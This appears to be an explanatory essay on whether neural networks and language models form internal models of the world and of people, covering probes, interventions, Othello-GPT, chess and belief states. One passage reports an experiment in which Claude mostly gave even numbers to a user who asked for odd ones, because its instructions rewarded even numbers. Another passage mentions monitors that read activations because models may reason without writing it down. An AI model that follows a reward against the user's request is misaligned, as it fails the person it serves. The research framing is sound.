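# Whether AI systems can build internal models of the world and of people from data

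## What would count as an internal model of the world or of a person?

An internal model, in artificial intelligence, is a pattern of numbers inside a system that corresponds to something outside it and helps to determine the system's output. It may represent a game board, a street plan, a falling ball or the person typing a question. Early programmers wrote such models by hand. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a tabletop using a small "block world" that people had built for it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with no built-in description of the world. Its developers train it to predict text, and any information it holds about places, objects or people comes from that training. Researchers disagree about whether this information amounts to an internal model, partly because they use the term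 to mean several different things.

The idea of an internal model predates AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the nervous system works by imitating outside events. He defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, so a model need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, looked nothing like the sea, but its pulleys and levers added up oscillations of different frequencies to produce a sum that rose and fell as the tide does. Craik argued that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out several actions and choose the best one before danger arrives. He added that any working model differs from its original and so must break down somewhere. A network that fails a single test may therefore still have a model.

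### How a network learns by prediction

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

Suppose a delivery company logs each round as a list of entries: left, right, straight on, parcel delivered. The log has no street names or positions. Engineers feed the start of a list to a network, which returns a probability for each possible next entry. If the driver turned left next and the network gave "left" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it gave 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22. A training algorithm then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over millions of examples. LLMs learn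 the same way from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers then usually turn them into assistants by training them further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

Information about the van's round could be in the weights, the activations or the context. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every round. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one particular list, and the context is the list so far. If the network has learned the street layout, the layout is in the weights, because the streets are the same every morning. The weights cannot hold the van's position at 10:40 on a particular Tuesday, so the network has to work it out from the context, and any result appears in the activations. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, points out that an LLM keeps no separate stored record of the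 state and derives it again from the context on each pass. If a dispatcher pasted a street map into the context, a correct answer about the streets would not be evidence that the network had learned the town.

### State, rule and simulator

The crudest way to predict the next turn is a lookup table, which pairs every sequence in the old logs with the turn that most often followed it. It works perfectly on a familiar round. But a round of 40 turns with three choices at each corner has 3⁴⁰ possible forms, about 12 billion billion, and a driver who takes an unusual detour soon produces a sequence that isn't in the table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version, now called Blockhead, that finds each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. LLMs are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that they memorize some passages word for word but also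 produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Still, the lookup table shows that good answers alone do not establish that a system has an internal model.

The least demanding thing people call a world model is a *representation of the current state*. The state is whatever affects what happens next. For the van, it consists of its corner, its heading and the parcels still on board. A town with 500 corners and four headings has only 2,000 combinations of corner and heading, and many different lists of turns end at the same one. A network that represents the van's corner and heading can treat all those lists alike, while the table has to store each of them separately.

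Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a definition. Let W be the real town with the van in it, and let α be the process that turns events in the town into a log. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the log into activations. Let φ be a simplified picture of the town, such as a pin on the dispatcher's map, and let g be a function that reads a pin position out of the activations. The network contains a world model if

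φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

which means that both ways of getting from the real van to the pin agree. One can go straight there by looking at the street, or go through the log and the network.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, since a sufficiently complicated g could do all the computation itself. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to be simple. For the model to count as *learned*, they also require that no equally simple function could recover the pin directly from the log. If the company had logged satellite coordinates, for example, finding the position in the activations would show very little. This problem is more common with text than one might expect, because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geography and some social facts before any network processes them.

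Their definition covers only the state. To work out where the van would go next, the network also needs a *rule for how the state changes*. For example, a left turn from this corner, heading north, puts the van on Station Road heading west, and a delivery takes one parcel off the load. In symbols, the rule is a probability p(s′ | s, a), the chance of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A network that finds the van's position from a list of past turns must have used something like this rule, but it may not be able to apply the rule to a turn that nobody has made.

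Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that learn what usually comes next from models that learn what a given action would cause. If drivers always avoid Canal Lane, a model of the first kind will correctly give a turn into it a probability near zero, but may still be unable to predict where a van would end up if it took that turn.

A *simulator* applies the rule repeatedly, using each predicted state as the next starting point. Researchers call one such run a rollout. With a simulator, the company could compare two orders for the remaining stops, or see how closing a bridge would affect the afternoon, without sending out a van. Craik had this kind of model in mind, but the rule has to be much more accurate for it to work. If the rule is right 99% of the time at each turn, and one error ruins the run, only about two-thirds of rollouts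 get through 40 turns.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a similar scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who sorts models by the questions people can answer with them. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a gravitational simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

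*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of the term "world model" and notes that people now apply it to video generators that have no notion of an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts systems by function: a renderer produces what a camera would show, a simulator updates the state of the world over time, and a planner picks actions. A claim that a system "has a world model" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind.

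### What a model of a person could be

The logs come from people, so a network trained on them might learn something about the driver as well as the town. The phrase "model of a person", like "model of the world", can mean different things.

One is a *list of inferred attributes*. After twenty entries, the activations might carry the information that this driver is new to the round, is running late and dislikes turning across traffic. Many drivers share such traits, and the network can represent them without identifying the driver. When the person is a chatbot's user, researchers call this a user model. An early real example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable as well as the best purpose-built methods of the time did. Li and colleagues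 treat that unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. That reading is fair, but the unit was judged against labels from people who had only the text, so a reviewer who was paid to sound delighted would be counted as delighted.

A *record of facts about a named person* might state that Rosa Marin joined the company in 2019, lives on Mill Street and has one speeding fine. The record may be stored in the weights, if documents about her were in the training data, or in the context, if a manager has pasted in her file. It resembles the lookup table, and it can be complete and accurate without indicating what she will do when the bridge closes.

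A *predictive model of the person* takes a situation and returns what Rosa would say or do in it, such as the detour she would choose or her answer to a request to work on Sunday. An LLM that receives data about one real person and answers in her place is often called a digital twin. A system can sometimes predict Rosa's choices accurately without any information about her. If nine drivers in ten turn left at a certain corner, "left" is a good prediction for her too. Evidence that a system models her in particular has to come from cases where she differs from other drivers.

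A researcher can compare the position encoded in the activations with the corner where the van actually stood. No method allows such a direct check of Rosa's mood or intentions, so the researcher has to rely on what she reports, what others judge and what she does afterwards.

### Does prediction force a model?

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the well-known argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that a system can become really good at guessing the next token only by grasping the "underlying reality" from which the text came. He extended this to people, saying that their behaviour comes from thoughts, feelings and ideas that a good enough predictor could deduce. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an example. A transcript records a student's question and a physics professor's answer, but not what the professor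 thought in between. To predict the answer accurately, a system has to predict those thoughts.

The view can be stated mathematically. Suppose nobody knows where the van started. After "left, right" it could be at any of several corners, and the best summary of the situation is a probability for each, which theorists call a belief state. Every new entry changes the probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the shape these belief states should form for artificial processes whose hidden states they knew. They then looked inside transformers, the usual architecture of LLMs, trained to predict the output of those processes. They found the predicted shapes in the activations, in a simple linear form, even when the shape was a fractal. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures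 in transformer representations* (2025), claims that a transformer that minimizes its prediction error *must* represent the probabilities of the entire future.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves, however, that for some data a next-token predictor can predict correctly even though the vector from which it makes its final prediction is not a belief state. In the delivery van example, the next entry on a long one-way street is "straight on" whatever the van's exact position, so the last step needs only those two words. At the following step the network can read the whole list again and recover whatever it left out. The position may still be present elsewhere in the network; Shai and colleagues found cases in which the belief state was spread over several layers.

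A more basic gap in the argument is that perfect prediction doesn't require a compact model, since an unlimited lookup table would also predict perfectly. The pressure to form a compact model has to come from limited storage, which can hold 2,000 positions but not 12 billion billion lists. It is much less clear how strong that pressure is in a network with an enormous number of weights. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because their memory and energy are so limited, and that LLMs can get by on far more specific rules.

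This is close to the opposing position, that prediction yields statistical shortcuts. Mitchell's standard example is a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions and became more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers tended to appear with malignant lesions in the training photographs. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes this criticism of generative AI in general in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He illustrates it with a generated video of a chess game in which a player slides his opponent's pawn sideways. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, holds the milder view that language models are useful models of how people process language, but that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine.

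Learning from text does not in principle limit LLMs to representing text. A popular sceptical argument holds that LLMs learn from strings of text and so can represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that by the same reasoning people, who learn language from sound, could represent only sound. The evidence they add concerns grammar, so it does not show that LLMs build internal models of the world.

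The better sceptical argument accepts that networks learn more than memorized strings, but questions the form of what they learn. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes this as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that work together well enough without forming one consistent picture. For the van, one such rule might be "after the bakery stop, expect two lefts". With enough of these rules, a researcher might even be able to read the van's location from the activations, so the two views are closer than their slogans suggest. They differ over how compact and consistent the learned structure is, and whether it still works when conditions change.

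### What evidence would favour each side

A simple probe is a small program trained to read one property from a network's activations. If a probe can find the van's corner in the activations, but the same probe fails on the raw log, that is evidence of an internal model. The evidence is stronger if the network also uses the information. Researchers test this with an intervention, altering the activations to encode a different corner and checking whether the predicted turns become the ones that are possible there. Millière and Buckner describe a further check, on mistakes. Suppose the network predicts an impossible turn, the probe shows that the activations encoded the wrong corner, and correcting the corner corrects the turn. Then the network probably has a model of the town that was wrong in this case, since a shortcut would give no reason to expect that pattern.

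Consistency is a harder test. If two lists of turns end at the same corner with the same parcels left, a network with a coherent map should make the same predictions from both about anything that depends only on the streets. A network that has learned only local rules will often make different ones. Closing a street is a still harder test. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, and that its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets. A network with a coherent map and a way of searching it should have found detours.

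For people, the corresponding evidence is a correct prediction of what Rosa does when she departs from what drivers like her usually do, in a kind of situation that her data did not cover. If the predictions stay the same when another driver of the same age and experience replaces her, the system has a model of a type of driver rather than of Rosa.

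## How can researchers tell what a network represents?

To build a probe for the van's position, the engineers run thousands of old logs through the delivery network, leaving its weights alone, and save the activations at the end of each log. The van also carried a satellite tracker, whose readings never went into the log, so the engineers know where it really was. They then look for multipliers that turn the saved activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on into an estimate of, say, how far north the van had got:

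estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

This is a linear probe. The engineers fit the multipliers on some of the logs and test them on the rest, because a probe can memorize the cases used to fit it. They usually report the result as R², which is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average position and 1 if it is always exactly right.

A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of possible activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, illustrates this with an AI of only three neurons. A researcher gives it many texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is one dimension, the line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. A new text with activations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.3, or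 about 0.67. A text with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so it is probably about something else. The same arithmetic applies to real networks, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Why a high score can mislead

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. If the activations only preserve the list of turns, a large neural network used as a probe could add them up, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the delivery network had done so. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) traces this objection to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. Linear probes reduce the risk because they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers can also retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those too, it is powerful enough that it could have scored well on the real labels without much help from the network.

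A probe's high score may also reflect the input rather than anything the network learned. A theorem called the data-processing inequality shows that activations computed from a log contain no more information about the van's position than the log does. The network can at most make that information easier to read. If the position was already easy to read, as in a log of satellite coordinates, a high score reveals very little about the network. Garg also cites experiments in which probes were accurate even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

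Finally, the network may not use the information the probe reads, and even a perfect probe score can't rule this out. For example, the activations might contain the number of left turns so far as a by-product of some other calculation, with no effect on the next prediction.

### The floor and the ceiling

Garg's remedy for the problem of the revealing input is to compare each score with two others. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input can reach without the network. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the whole input. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

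share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to do meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies of the same question, such as trials of one drug. The network received each study's result and its sampling variance, σ², which measures how much chance could have affected that result. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never received. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so to weight the studies correctly, the network has to estimate τ² from the spread of their results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor was based on the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling on both the variances and the results. Garg could calculate both exactly, having generated the data.

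For the largest network, the probe scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82:

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78

Garg then changed the data so that most of the scatter came from chance and less of it from real differences between studies. The probe's score fell to 0.40, while the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling fell to 0.47:

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier studies contained less information about τ². No method could have scored above 0.47 on them, and the activations still held about the same share of the available information. Conditional probing, an older method, would have wrongly suggested that the representation had got worse. It measures only how much the activations add to the simple features, and that gain roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

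The network's final estimates did get worse, though. Before the change, their error was within 3% of that of an ideal statistician who already knew τ². Afterwards, it was more than twice the statistician's. Some of the gap could come from τ² being harder to estimate, but τ² also matters less to the weights when chance dominates, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The network seems to have kept the information but used it less well, and a probe cannot detect how well a network uses information.

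The same formula makes scores from different datasets comparable. Garg applied it to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, to test whether its activations reflected real biological variation between cells. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, but a measure of how thoroughly the laboratory had sequenced each cell scored 0.60 alone. On another the probe scored 0.57, over a floor of 0.13. The shares recovered were similar, at 57% and 52%.

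The result depends on which simple features the researcher picks, because a weak set gives a low floor and makes the network look better than it is. Garg therefore recommends stating the choice before looking at the scores, and reporting several floors when no set is the obvious choice. The ceiling is also hard to set for LLMs, because nobody can calculate how much a passage of ordinary text reveals. Garg usually sets it to 1, which can only make the share smaller. When Garg re-scored four well-known LLM studies this way, some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

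### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe can read. Suppose the probe's reading places the van at a corner north of the canal where the only way on is right. An engineer leaves the log unchanged but shifts the activations from h to h + αv, where v is the probe's direction and α is the size of the shift, so that the reading matches a corner south of the canal where the only way on is left. The probability of "left" should jump if the network uses this information; otherwise, the network should keep predicting "right".

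An engineer can also delete the direction from the activations and see whether the predictions get worse, or copy in the activations from a different round and see whether the predictions change to match that round. Whatever the method, the engineer should say beforehand which output ought to change and how. Almost any large change to the activations will alter the network's output somehow, so a random change of the same size makes a good comparison.

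Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran two experiments of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic. They used one network to turn activations into a written description and another to turn a description back into activations. In the first experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", normally ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already referred to a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and its mention of carrots to cheese. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations at that one point in the text. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most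 common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

This suggests that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance, but adding "mouse" to the activations might make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. The second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, while a formula in the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers would bring a penalty. Odd answers increased by more than a random change could produce, and every answer was still a number.

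This is the better evidence because the edit contained no odd number for the model to repeat. But Claude always gave odd numbers when the formula was absent, so the edit may have erased the information about the reward without turning it into a penalty. To tell which happened, researchers would need a case in which "no reward" and "penalty" lead to different answers.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their rhyme edit may have failed so often because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several words, or was lost in the conversion into text and back. The delivery network might store the van's position in two places, and an engineer who changed only one of them would wrongly conclude that the network did not use the position.

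### Putting activations into words

Probes and targeted interventions require someone to guess in advance what the network might represent. If the engineers never wonder whether the network tracks the driver's tiredness, they will not train a probe for it. Researchers have therefore begun training LLMs, called decoders, to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, trained a decoder to answer questions about an LLM's activations. Each training example contained an instruction, such as to be a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, such as to name the colour of the sky. They ran both through the LLM and saved activations from one of its middle layers. The decoder, a second copy of the same LLM, received these activations in place of words, together with a question about how the assistant would speak, and they trained it to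 answer "like a pirate". A more capable LLM wrote the 16,732 examples.

A decoder trained this way could take a shortcut. The activations at the instruction's words carry traces of those words, so the decoder could repeat them without learning anything about how the model would behave. In some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore gave the decoder only the activations from the later request, where the instruction leaves a fainter trace. In one test, they told the model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and then asked it to write a sentence containing "antidote". The model's sentence was about a codebreaker, which would fit Alan Turing equally well. The decoder had only the activations at the request, but it correctly identified the persona's great discovery as information theory.

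Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added a bottleneck. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, and for each token it passes only the 16 most active ones to the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot pick concepts to suit a particular answer. Huang and colleagues trained the two parts together on web text cut into short pieces. The LLM under study read the first two pieces, the encoder compressed the LLM's activations from the second, and the decoder predicted the third. This stage needs no labelled examples, so researchers can add training data simply by using more web pages. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the LLM assumed about its user.

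Decoders can also give answers that have no basis in the model under study. A decoder is in effect a very powerful probe trained on much of the internet, so it can infer a plausible answer from a few clues whether or not the model did. The training labels can add to this problem. In LatentQA, they describe what the instruction called for, so if the model had ignored the pirate instruction, the decoder would still have learned to answer "like a pirate". Questions can also cause errors because they contain hints. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering decoder, simple changes of wording shifted its scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the decoder gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

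Their main method, the pair of networks from the rhyme experiment, does not use questions. The first network describes activations, and training rewards it when the second can rebuild the original activations from the description. The descriptions still contained false claims at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. They were more reliable on themes than on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words were more often true. The researchers could check claims about the text given to the model, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what it was planning or assuming.

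The bottleneck in Huang and colleagues' system lets a person partly check the decoder's answers by looking up which concepts were active when it gave them. They asked the decoder about an LLM that had refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing user safety. In about half of its answers, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason, and a concept whose description includes legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This is weak support for the decoder's explanation, because the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active in much ordinary text.

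They had better support for a claim about arithmetic. The LLM often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder's answers sometimes mentioned dates, where 9/11 does come after 9/9. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing the neurons associated with dates corrected the mistake. That intervention makes the explanation convincing, which the decoder's answers alone could not do.

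Anthropic has used such tools despite these weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs during the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to generate hypotheses to check by other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues for reading activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

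## Do networks trained only on game moves work out the board?

Board games suit probes and interventions because a researcher can compute the true position after any list of moves and compare it with the probe's output. In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A game transcript lists only the squares where the discs were placed, such as E3, D3, C5. It omits colours and flips, although a disc may change colour several times and the legal moves depend on the colours.

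### Reading and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such transcripts. A program generated the games by picking random legal moves, so the network could learn what was legal but nothing about good play. It received each square as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that C4 is next to B4 or that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network could not have been repeating memorized games.

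They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because such a powerful probe might have worked out the board itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. That error rate counts against her explanation, because it means the probe couldn't reconstruct the board from just any activations that carried traces of the moves.

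The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and, without changing the list of moves, adjusted the network's activations until the probe's reading of a single square changed, say from white to black at E6. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of tests, they used edited boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it can't have memorized the right moves for those positions.

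### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

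Labelling discs "black" and "white" gives the same information as labelling them "mine" and "theirs" if one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one description into the other. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum of activations can't reverse the meaning of one term depending on another. The "mine" and "theirs" description suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that drew only on every second move, which would help it separate the two players' discs.

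Editing the board became simpler too. They turned one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove these results, and she now accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it.

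### How much of the score comes from flips?

A score of 99% still overstates how much the network had to work out. The transcript shows which squares are occupied, and the order of the moves largely shows who placed each disc. Only the flips need real computation. Garg therefore set a baseline with a classifier that was given only whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how many moves ago. These features describe the board as if no disc ever flipped. The classifier was right 80% of the time on the black/white/empty task, against 46% for always giving the most common answer. Much of that accuracy came from empty squares; on occupied ones it was right only 64% of the time.

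Garg's linear black/white probe scored 0.74, which is below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.81. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board completely, so this probe recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, including flips, therefore still holds in the form Nanda and colleagues gave it.

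The nonlinear black/white probe is harder to judge. In Garg's analysis it scored 0.89 and achieved only 45% of the possible improvement over the baseline, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original experiment. At the 98% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported, the figure would be roughly 90%.

Garg also points out that a floor that included rough rules for guessing flips would be higher than 0.80, so the share recovered would be smaller. It matters how good such rules could be, because some researchers think the network itself consists largely of them.

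### One board or many local rules?

Othello-GPT has to work out the current position in fewer sequential steps than a person following a transcript, who would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to apply the changes one after another. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which student researchers looked for that route. They found individual neurons that acted on small parts of the board. One followed roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when one of those discs belongs to the other player, and other neurons then have to outweigh it. The students concluded that the network probably combines a great many such rules rather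 than using a single compact method. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without a simple underlying model.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 holds one of the player's discs. In one late layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

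They also tested whether particular neurons did what their trees described. A move may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They switched off the neurons associated with one such pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value. For squares away from the centre, this happened in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% where a different pattern did. The neurons clearly matter, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move's probability from falling that far.

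Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network does not rely on one procedure. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares left are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network had not stopped using it.

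These findings are evidence about how the network computes and uses the board, but they don't show that the board is absent. The neurons Singh and colleagues describe respond to what is on particular squares, and most are in layers after those that assemble the position. If every rule worked directly from the move list, changing the network's internal record of one square would not reliably make its predictions fit the new position, least of all on boards that no game can reach. The local-rules view is more convincing as an account of how the network updates the board. The network seems to represent the state without having learned a general form of the flipping rule.

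Mitchell takes Othello-GPT's inability to adapt to a 10 × 10 board as a sign that it lacks an abstract model. The test is somewhat unfair because Othello-GPT has only 60 symbols for squares and could not name a move in the extra rows. Changing the rules on the same board is fairer. In *MetaOthello* (2026), a game consists of a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how each move changes the board, and one transformer learns several such games. The transformer represented the board in largely the same way for all of them, and researchers could use a probe trained on one variant to edit its internal board in another. Othello-GPT is a small network, but other models also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that they learned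 very similar board features.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test of whether a network predicts the same futures from different histories that lead to the same state.

### Chess and the players behind the moves

Random games are unusually good training data because they cover a wide range of positions. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by human players, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal moves, and the best nonlinear probe got more than 9% of squares wrong. This could mean that networks learn the board only from artificial data, or that the human dataset was too small.

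In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested this by training a network on 16 million chess games that people had played online. The network read each game one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. The larger of two versions made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't copying games.

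Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's activations to remove a piece it was about to move, without changing the transcript. Before the edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, because many of them moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was not perfectly precise, since it also made the probe's reading of some other pieces less distinct. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a network needs random play to learn the board, given enough human games.

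Human games also carry information about the players. Strong and weak players tend to choose different moves in the same position, so estimating the players' skill can help a network predict moves. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69% on an untrained one. The wide gap in ratings makes the groups easier to tell apart, and the untrained network is a weak comparison, since a simple count of blunders might do better.

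Karvonen also showed that the network's estimate of player skill affects its play. He computed a "skill" direction by subtracting the average activations in low-rated games from those in high-rated games. Subtracting this direction from the larger network's activations cut its score against Stockfish from 70% to 12%. Adding it made little difference in ordinary games, but raised the score from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. It seems that after the random moves, the network predicted the moves of bad players, even though it could play better.

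This is a small example of a network inferring a trait of the people who produced its data without being explicitly trained to. The network models a person only in a very weak sense, because it infers a single attribute that many players share.

### Hidden cards and degrees of belief

In Othello and chess, the moves completely determine the position, but in poker they don't, because each player has cards that the others can't see. A predictor can at best assign probabilities to the possible hands.

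Suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.3 and a weak one with probability 0.7. The opponent raises the bet 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. After one raise, the probability of a strong hand becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

After a second raise it is about 0.87. The probability that the next bet is a raise changes with it, from 0.38 at the start to 0.58 after one raise and 0.72 after two. A network that predicts bets well therefore has to track this belief or something equivalent, such as the number of raises so far.

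Shai and colleagues use a general version of this calculation in which the hidden state can also change between observations. They write the belief as a row of probabilities, η. For each possible observation x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

In the poker example the hand never changes, so the table for a raise has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

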